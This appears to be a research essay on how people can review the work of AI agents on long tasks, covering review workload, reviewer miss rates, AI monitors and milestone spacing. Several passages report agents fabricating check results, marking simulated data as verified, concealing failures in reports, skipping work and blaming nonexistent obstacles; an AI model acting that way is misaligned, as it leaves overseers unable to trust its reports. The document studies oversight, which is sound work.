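A reviewer who approves a whole task's changes at once has to read them first, and the changes from longer tasks take longer to read. If review takes a tenth of the time a person would have needed to do the work, 40 hours of work takes 4 hours to review, and 400 hours of work takes a full working week. Evidence from one software company suggests that reviewers who can't find this time read less. Reviewers can also miss defects in work that takes only minutes to review.

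### How many agents one person can review

On the same assumption, the number of agents a reviewer can keep up with is

agents per reviewer = hours available for review / (0.1 × human-equivalent hours per agent)

The table applies this to someone who spends a whole 40-hour week reviewing.

| How each agent runs | Human-equivalent hours per week | Review per week | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
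| At a person's speed, in office hours | 40 | 4 hours | 10 |
| Eight times as fast, in office hours | 320 | 32 hours | 1.25 |
| Eight times as fast, day and night | 1,344 | 134 hours | 0.3 |

In the last case, reviewing a single agent's work takes more than three full-time people. Someone following ten of the fast agents during office hours would have 45 seconds for each human-equivalent hour of work. Even agents that work at a person's speed can produce too much to review. At Anthropic, where agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, spending a tenth as long on review as the agents spent working would take 60% of employees' time.

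The tenth is only an assumption, and the true ratio must vary widely. A week of debugging may end in a one-line fix that takes five minutes to read. But a 400-hour system made of ten 40-hour parts has 45 pairs of parts that could interact badly, so reviewing it may take more than ten times as long as reviewing one part. To check whether an analysis used the right data, a reviewer may have to redo much of it.

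Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for long agent tasks. The closest figures come from company records of how long a change waits for approval, including nights, weekends and time the reviewer spends on other work.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

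The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mostly by giving more of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
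| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled while human coverage fell, roughly nine times as many pull requests got no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approved without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked, and the records don't show which.

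Careful review also became slower. At first, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same developer in the same month.

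The company's usual measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than fix it. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer problems, so the revert rate could stay flat while hidden defects build up. The revert rate also doesn't measure whether code has become harder to maintain, and changes merged near the end of the study had little time to fail.

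The number of bug fixes is more worrying but hard to interpret. AI use at April 2026 levels had raised each developer's bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold and total pull requests 1.8-fold, He and colleagues estimate. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after an AI-labelled change than in the week after other changes. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they may just have been busier.

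The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence against a slow decline. It also covers only one company, which put no limit on its developers' AI budgets and had many new projects, the kind of project where AI helped most.

### Much more code, few more releases

People who still have to approve the work may limit how much of it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

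Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights (my choice of weights would be arbitrary in any case, so these are only illustrative), is

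output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where code and human effort both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8, a 180% increase, and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The results fit this explanation, but they don't prove that review holds releases back. One release can include any number of code changes, and people also have to decide what is worth building. Demand may be another limit. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. If much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing, hiring more reviewers wouldn't help.

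### Confident reviewers and silent defects

More time for review helps only if reviewers find the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automated check in two, and passed the check but contained a planted defect in the other two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

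Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants had not simply accepted the code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows how far participants got across all the silent defects.

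| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automated check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. The most common failure was checking something, but not the right thing. Asking a reviewer to "check the code" may therefore achieve little unless the reviewer knows which requirements the tests leave out.

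Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a defect creates extra work, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%.

A recent failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, agents that usually succeed will get less careful reviews.

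The tasks were short and the stakes low, so a programmer might look harder at code her own company depends on. But four of the six tasks contained a defect, and participants saw their results halfway through, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers have. The catch rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% isn't a general estimate of what reviewers catch.

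Passing tests can mislead managers of experienced programmers as well as novices. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. The agents tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested agents also couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

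### What a finished result doesn't show

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), the most visible form of oversight among the developers studied was reviewing work after the agent had finished. Few of them monitored the agent much while it worked, and even a careful reviewer can't learn everything from the finished result.

The result may not show how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and in 25 of them the failure began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a search or check it had never done. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified, so someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

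Skipped work is even harder to notice. If an agent searches 120 of 200 contracts for a clause and reports nine matches, its report can look just like one based on all 200. Low effort is also hard to detect. An agent could give up on an approach that was working and blame an obstacle that doesn't exist. A reviewer who receives a weak result with a plausible excuse can't tell from that result alone whether the agent could have done better, but comparing the agent's work on similar tasks gives better evidence.

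Later work can also hide an early mistake. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the original error typically came 18% of the way through a run. In a 400-hour task, that would be around hour 72, and more than 300 hours of later work might depend on the mistake. Their runs were much shorter, and an AI model identified the errors, so long tasks may not follow the same pattern. If they do, reviewing intermediate results would give people a chance to catch the error sooner.

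The full record of a run often contains clues that the result leaves out. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. However, a person needs even more time to read the record than to read the result.

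### Summaries backed by evidence

The easiest way to shorten a long record is to have the agent summarise its own work, but the summary will probably repeat the agent's mistakes. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed runs for a finding, so even an honest summary would have repeated the error. Summaries can also be dishonest, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures.

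A safer summary links each claim to the original record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes using ordinary software, with no AI model, to collect evidence from an agent's record or code and group it by what the agent was doing. A separate AI model, the monitor, then reads the evidence and lists decisions the user should check, with links to the sources. For instance, if the agent deleted saved data while tidying up, the user could go straight to the command that deleted it.

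The researchers tested this on real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. They cut each record off just before the objection and asked eight models to find the decision behind it. The models' average score rose slightly, from 0.42 with the ordinary record to 0.47 with the organised evidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even with the organised evidence, the models missed many of the decisions behind users' objections.

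The test also measured what AI monitors found, not whether people reviewed better with the monitors' help. A reader may trust a claim more because it has a link, without opening the link. Evidence links also work best for things the agent did. To find that it skipped 80 contracts, someone has to compare the record with a list of the contracts it was supposed to read.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read everything, which no person has time to do. The best measurements of how its judgment compares with people's come from reviews of scientific papers, not of agents' work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Such a reviewer would be a useful addition, but someone would have to weed out the nearly one in five of those points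 that were incorrect.

AI reviewers were less successful as replacements for people. Three of them together made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. The overlap between AI reviewers was also higher, at 20.9% compared with 3.4% between humans. Adding a second AI reviewer may therefore catch fewer new problems than adding a second person, especially if both AI reviewers tend to miss the same problems as the agent that did the work.

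*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people who received AI reviews at a large AI conference. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions rather than counts of missed errors.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent AI judge reading the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed agent runs, compared with 33% for human review. These figures should carry little weight, because they too came from an AI model and nobody reran the tasks with either kind of reviewer.

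### Choosing what people read

When people can't review everything carefully, they have to choose between skimming all of it and reading some of it well. In an invented example, agents complete a hundred 40-hour tasks a month, ten of which contain a serious defect. A careful review takes 4 hours and catches 80% of defects. One full-time reviewer has 160 hours a month, enough for 40 tasks. If she picks them at random, she will catch about 3 of the 10 defects. She could instead skim all 100 tasks for about an hour and a half each, but she would have to catch 32% of defects to do as well. The experiment with silent defects suggests that general checks of this kind find very little.

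She can do better by combining a random sample with AI review. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 20 tasks, which contain 6 of the 10 defects. She reads those 20 and a random 20 of the other 80.

| What she reads | Defects she can expect to catch |
|---|---|
| 40 tasks at random | 3.2 |
| 20 flagged tasks and 20 others at random | 5.6 |

Reading the random half finds less than one defect on average, but over several months it shows how many problems the AI reviewer misses. The gain depends on how well the AI reviewer chooses tasks and how well she reads them. If she catches only 39% of defects, as participants did in the experiment, she will find fewer than three even with the AI reviewer's help. In every scenario where she reads carefully, nobody reads the other 60 tasks, so the team should make sure it can still undo them.

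## Dividing long tasks into reviewable milestones

A team can undo unreviewed work only if it has kept an earlier version worth returning to. Dividing a task into milestones, intermediate results that a person can judge before work continues, provides such versions. It also shortens each review. For example, ten milestones can split the 40-hour review of a 400-hour project into ten half-day reviews.

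### What makes a milestone reviewable

A milestone needs a result that a reviewer can judge without the parts the agent hasn't built yet, so stopping the agent now and then isn't enough. "Half the code is written" is a bad milestone because half a program usually doesn't run, and nobody can say whether it is right. The reviewer also needs a test written before the work began, or she may end up judging whatever the agent happened to produce.

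The other two conditions concern what happens if she rejects the result. The team needs a saved state to return to, and no later work should depend on the result until she approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends putting human review where it can still change the outcome, and a rejection changes little if the agent has already built three more weeks of work on the rejected part.

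Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add gift cards, a project that would take a human expert 120 hours. (The example is invented.)

| Milestone | Hours since the last one | How a person tests it | What the team can return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4 | The finance manager works out the card balance in 12 written examples and compares her answers with the agent's | The original request |
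| Plan for the data and code | 8 | A programmer checks that the plan covers every rule and leaves old order records alone | The approved specification |
| Card ledger, without web pages | 28 | The ledger gives the right balance in the 12 examples and in 5 new ones | The approved plan |
| Checkout in a test copy of the shop | 55 | Staff buy, spend and refund cards | The approved ledger |
| Sale to 100 customers | 25 | After a week, the balances match the shop's accounts | The shop with gift cards switched off |

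If the last test succeeds, the shop starts selling cards to everyone.

One of the 12 examples might cover a customer who pays partly by gift card and then returns an item. If the agent has assumed that the whole refund goes to the customer's bank card, the finance manager finds the mistake at hour 4 and corrects it in a sentence. If nobody notices until staff try out the checkout at hour 95, the agent will have worked for 91 more hours based on that assumption.

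The last milestone only partly meets the conditions. Switching off gift cards doesn't take back the ones already sold, so the shop limits the sale to 100 customers, few enough to refund by hand.

Waiting for sign-off also delays the agent's work. Suppose the finance manager needs half a day to answer, the agent could do 4 hours of work in that time, and she approves nine specifications in ten. If the agent keeps working in a separate copy, it wastes 0.4 hours on average, compared with 4 hours if it waits. Continuing is then better, as long as the team is willing to throw the extra work away. A reviewer may find it harder to reject a plan if the agent has already spent a day building on it.

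### Testing intermediate checks with 48 people

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a way to calculate where checks should go in a task with many steps. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents through five tasks, such as booking a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end, but one of them said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

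People handled errors in much the same way whichever agent they used. They first checked whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to fix that step and waited while it redid everything from there on.

The formula adds up the time this cycle takes. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is the time to confirm step j, plus the expected time for the rest of the task if everything so far is right, plus the expected time for repairs and the remaining work if something is wrong:

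T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × [D(m) + F + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

- C is the time to confirm step j.
- P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right.
- Pₘ is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. The sum covers every m from i + 1 to j.
- D(m) is the time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m.
- F is the time to explain the correction.
- R(m, j) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
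- V(x) is the expected time to finish from a verified step x if all later checks are in the best places.

A program starts at the last step, which always gets a check, and works backwards. For each earlier step, it finds the best later step to check next.

In a five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, 90% for the third and 85% for each of the last two, so it would get all five right only 32% of the time. Confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the person has verified step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5. A check after step 4 would come just one step before the final check, which has to happen anyway.

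Zhou and colleagues then tested the method with 48 people, using a simulated agent whose speed and errors they controlled. Participants supervised it as it filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited images (12 steps) and played the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). They did each kind of task once with a check only at the end and once with intermediate checks as well. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

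Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Participants also confirmed 38% faster on average at each check because they had fewer steps to consider.

The experiment probably overstates the time saved, because every paired task contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues used for their calculations, the agent would have completed about a third of the tasks without an error, and on those tasks intermediate checks only add time. The experiment also used a single check at the end as its comparison, so it is good evidence that a few intermediate checks beat none, but it doesn't show that the calculated positions beat evenly spaced ones.

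The method assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that the person doesn't know the task well and so has to review it from the start, that errors carry over into later steps, and that everything before a successful check is correct. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials with commercial agents.

The tasks were also short, at about four minutes each. A project of several weeks involves the same trade-off, but the saving could be much larger or smaller.

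### A simple rule for spacing reviews

Zhou and colleagues' formula needs a success rate for every step, which nobody has for a 120-hour project. The simple model of spoiled work used earlier gives a cruder rule that needs only r, the agent's errors per hour of work, and c, the hours of the agent's work that one review is worth. The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error.

If reviews come every T hours, each error spoils about T/2 hours of work, which gives

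cost per hour = c/T + rT/2

The total is smallest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means −c/T² + r/2 = 0, or

T = √(2c/r)

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the team loses as much to reviews as to spoiled work.

Computer engineers have used this rule for half a century. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) credits it to Young, whose 1974 paper was about how often a computer should save its state in case it crashes. Saving takes time, but a crash loses all work done since the last save. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for how often to re-evaluate an agent whose performance drifts, and traces the reasoning to 1956 work on factory quality control.

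Suppose the 17.4-hour horizon of the early Claude Mythos Preview is a half-life, with the same risk of failure in every hour. The failure rate is then ln 2 / 17.4, or about 0.04 per hour. Suppose also that each review costs as much as 15 minutes of the agent's work.

| | 17.4-hour half-life | 174-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between reviews | 3.5 hours | 11 hours |
| Reviews per 100 hours of work | 28 | 9 |
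| Reviews in a task as long as the half-life | 5 | 16 |
| Share of work lost to reviews and errors | 14% | 4.5% |

An agent with ten times the half-life needs about a third as many reviews per hour of work, but about three times as many per task if its tasks are also ten times as long.

These numbers shouldn't be used to schedule reviews. The half-life model and the 17.4-hour figure are both uncertain, and failing a METR task isn't the same as making an error that a reviewer could find.

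The average loss of T/2 also holds only if the reviewer can tell where the agent's mistake began and keep the good work before it, as Zhou and colleagues' participants usually could. A computer that crashes halfway between two saves stops immediately and loses half a stretch of work, but an agent that makes a mistake carries on until the review. If the team then has to go back to the last approved milestone, it loses the whole stretch, and the best interval is √(c/r), or 2.5 hours instead of 3.5.

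The interval doesn't have to be exact. Reviewing half or twice as often as the rule recommends raises the total overhead by only a quarter, in this example from 14% to about 18% of the work. A team can use the rule to decide roughly how many milestones a project needs, then place them at points where there is something to judge. If each review of the gift-card project takes 2 hours, the rule gives about 12 milestones for the agent with the 17.4-hour half-life and about 4 for the one with the 174-hour half-life, so the five in the table would suit the second agent.

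The rule spaces reviews evenly because it assumes that the error rate and the effort per review stay the same. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) instead model an agent that doesn't fully know what the person wants. Each review corrects the agent's course, but its work then drifts from what she wants until the next one. Reviews also take more effort as the draft grows. They prove that the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter, so people should check more often near the start. Experiments with literature reviews and web pages supported this.

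That result depends heavily on the assumption that later reviews take more effort. If every review took the same effort, the other assumptions would favour equal gaps up to the last review. A reviewer who reads only the work added since the last approved milestone may therefore have less reason to concentrate reviews near the start than one who rereads the whole draft each time.

The best interval also depends on how the run is going. *Cadence* (2026) had an AI monitor inspect a coding agent at fixed intervals and give it advice. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without a monitor, making the interval five times longer cut the share it solved from 23.87% to 14.19%. On 145 tasks that it had solved alone, it did better with less frequent advice. A person's advice might do less harm than the AI monitor's to a run that is going well, but the result is still a reason to shorten the interval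 after a milestone fails and lengthen it after several succeed.

### When reviewers miss errors, or errors do lasting harm

Reviewers miss errors, and what a team should do about this depends on why they miss them. Suppose each review has a chance q of catching an error that is still in the work, and that misses are pure luck. An error then spoils half a stretch before the first review and another full stretch for each review that misses it, so

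cost per hour = c/T + rT × (1/q − 1/2)

The best interval gets shorter, because a later review may catch errors that an earlier one missed. Suppose instead that the reviewer always catches a share q of the errors and can never see the others, perhaps because she doesn't know that part of the system. More frequent reviews don't help with the errors she can't see, so she should choose the interval based only on those she can catch. These are rarer than errors overall, so the best interval gets longer.

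In the experiment with silent defects, participants fixed 39%. With that catch rate, the 17.4-hour half-life and 15-minute reviews, the best intervals are:

| What the reviewer catches | Best interval |
|---|---|
| Every error | 3.5 hours |
| 39% of errors at each review, by luck | 1.7 hours |
| The same 39% every time, and never the others | 5.7 hours |

A team whose reviewers miss many errors should find out why before it schedules more reviews. If the reviewers are tired or rushed, shorter, more frequent reviews might help. If they lack the knowledge to spot the errors, the team needs a different reviewer or a better test.

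Missed errors also affect which saved versions are worth keeping. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied computers whose data can become corrupted without anyone noticing at first. By the time someone notices, the latest save may already contain the corrupted data, so the computer has to keep several saves. A team that reviews milestones has to keep several approved versions for the same reason. If a reviewer catches an error only 39% of the time, the error has a 23% chance of getting past three reviews in a row. A team that keeps only its last three approved versions would then have no clean one left. Programmers can keep every version of their code at little cost, but keeping every version of a large database is more expensive.

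Aupy and colleagues also consider verifying the data immediately before a save, so that the saved data is known to be correct. A human sign-off does the same for a milestone, but it is only as reliable as the reviewer is at catching errors.

Lasting harm justifies more frequent review only if it builds up until somebody notices, as when the shop charges every customer a wrong price. If each hour of delay does damage worth three hours of work, on top of the hour of work it spoils, the best interval halves, from 3.5 hours to about 1.8. When an agent emails private records to the wrong customer, the harm is done at once and an earlier review wouldn't reduce it, so a person or an automated check has to approve such an action beforehand.

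In the gift-card project, both kinds of harm are possible only once real customers can buy cards. The first four milestones can follow the spacing rule loosely, but the sale to 100 customers needs approval in advance and frequent checks afterwards. People who favour keeping sign-off at fixed stages would want a person to approve that sale however good the agent becomes.

### Where errors enter long runs

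Early milestones are more useful if errors tend to occur early, as Wang and colleagues found in their 95 failed runs. They recorded what the agents were doing when the original error occurred.

| Stage at which the error entered | Runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Receiving the task | 13 |
| Planning | 24 |
| Carrying out the plan | 34 |
| Interpreting results | 10 |
| Checking the work | 9 |
| Recovering from a problem or finishing | 5 |

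In 37 of the 95 cases, the error occurred while the agents were still receiving or planning the task. Reviewing the specification or plan could in principle have caught these errors before any work depended on them, and Claude Code users reject plans fairly often. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

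Even a careful early review can't catch everything, though. In 36 of the 68 failed runs whose records contradicted the error, the contradiction appeared only after the error had entered. A good milestone plan therefore retests earlier results, as the gift-card project does when staff use the approved ledger in a test checkout.

After finding an error, a reviewer often has to do more than restore the agent to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. If the gift-card specification is wrong about refunds, the reviewer has to correct it before running the agent again, because rerunning from the approved specification would produce the same wrong ledger.

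The agents themselves were bad at this kind of repair. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the original error. The new plan typically changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief.

People can also restart a run from the wrong step. In 88 of the runs, human labellers had marked the step they considered decisive. Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step in 37 of these, usually because the plan or the agents' list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Restoring the state just before the labelled step would have kept that assumption.

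Wang and colleagues also examined which controls would have addressed the errors. Setting goals, limits and acceptance tests before the work began would have addressed 67% of them. Rechecking beliefs against the outside world before acting on them would have addressed 43%, and recording the source of each stored fact would have addressed 38%. These figures only weakly support writing a milestone's test in advance, because they are also a language model's untested judgments. The median run was only 9 steps in one of the two main groups and 33 in the other, and the tasks were questions and programming problems in test environments.

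### Tasks that are hard to divide

The spacing rule assumes that a team can put a milestone wherever it wants one. Longer time horizons may make this harder. METR chooses tasks that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces", and excludes jobs such as searching 10 million words for a few facts, which many people could do in parallel. An agent whose horizon grows from 40 hours to 400 has become better at long work whose parts depend on each other. If people delegate more of such work, a growing share of what agents do may be hard to divide into milestones.

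Work can be inspected in stages even when later parts depend on earlier ones. A milestone only requires a point where one person can stop and judge what exists so far. An inspector checks a house's foundations before the builders put up the walls, because the walls depend on them. This dependence makes early review more valuable, since an early mistake can affect more of the later work.

Even debugging, which METR gives as an example of a task that can't be split, often has stages. Suppose a shop's software loses one order in 10,000, and finding out why would take an expert 60 hours. The agent could first write a program that reproduces the fault on demand, which a reviewer can run. It could then identify the cause and show that removing it stops the fault. After that, it could propose a fix, and the shop could watch for lost orders for a month. These steps can't be done in parallel, but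 a person can review each one before the next begins.

These stages are less regular than those of the gift-card project, because nobody knows in advance how long each will take. The agent might spend 5 hours or 50 reproducing the fault. A team can also require a review after a set time, such as 15 hours, even if the agent has found nothing. The reviewer then judges a list of the causes the agent has ruled out and the evidence against each. That is harder to assess than a working program, and she may have to learn much of what the agent has learned. If the review therefore takes four times as long, the best interval between reviews doubles under the spacing rule.

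Some work has no useful intermediate result. An agent that redesigns how a database stores its records may have nothing to measure until the whole redesign runs, and a reviewer can't tell from half of it whether the new design will be faster. Sometimes the team can create a milestone by asking for a small prototype first, though a design that works for a thousand records may fail for a billion. Otherwise the team has to accept one long unsupervised stretch, but it can still keep the agent in a separate copy of the system, set the final test before work begins, and budget for the possibility of throwing everything away.
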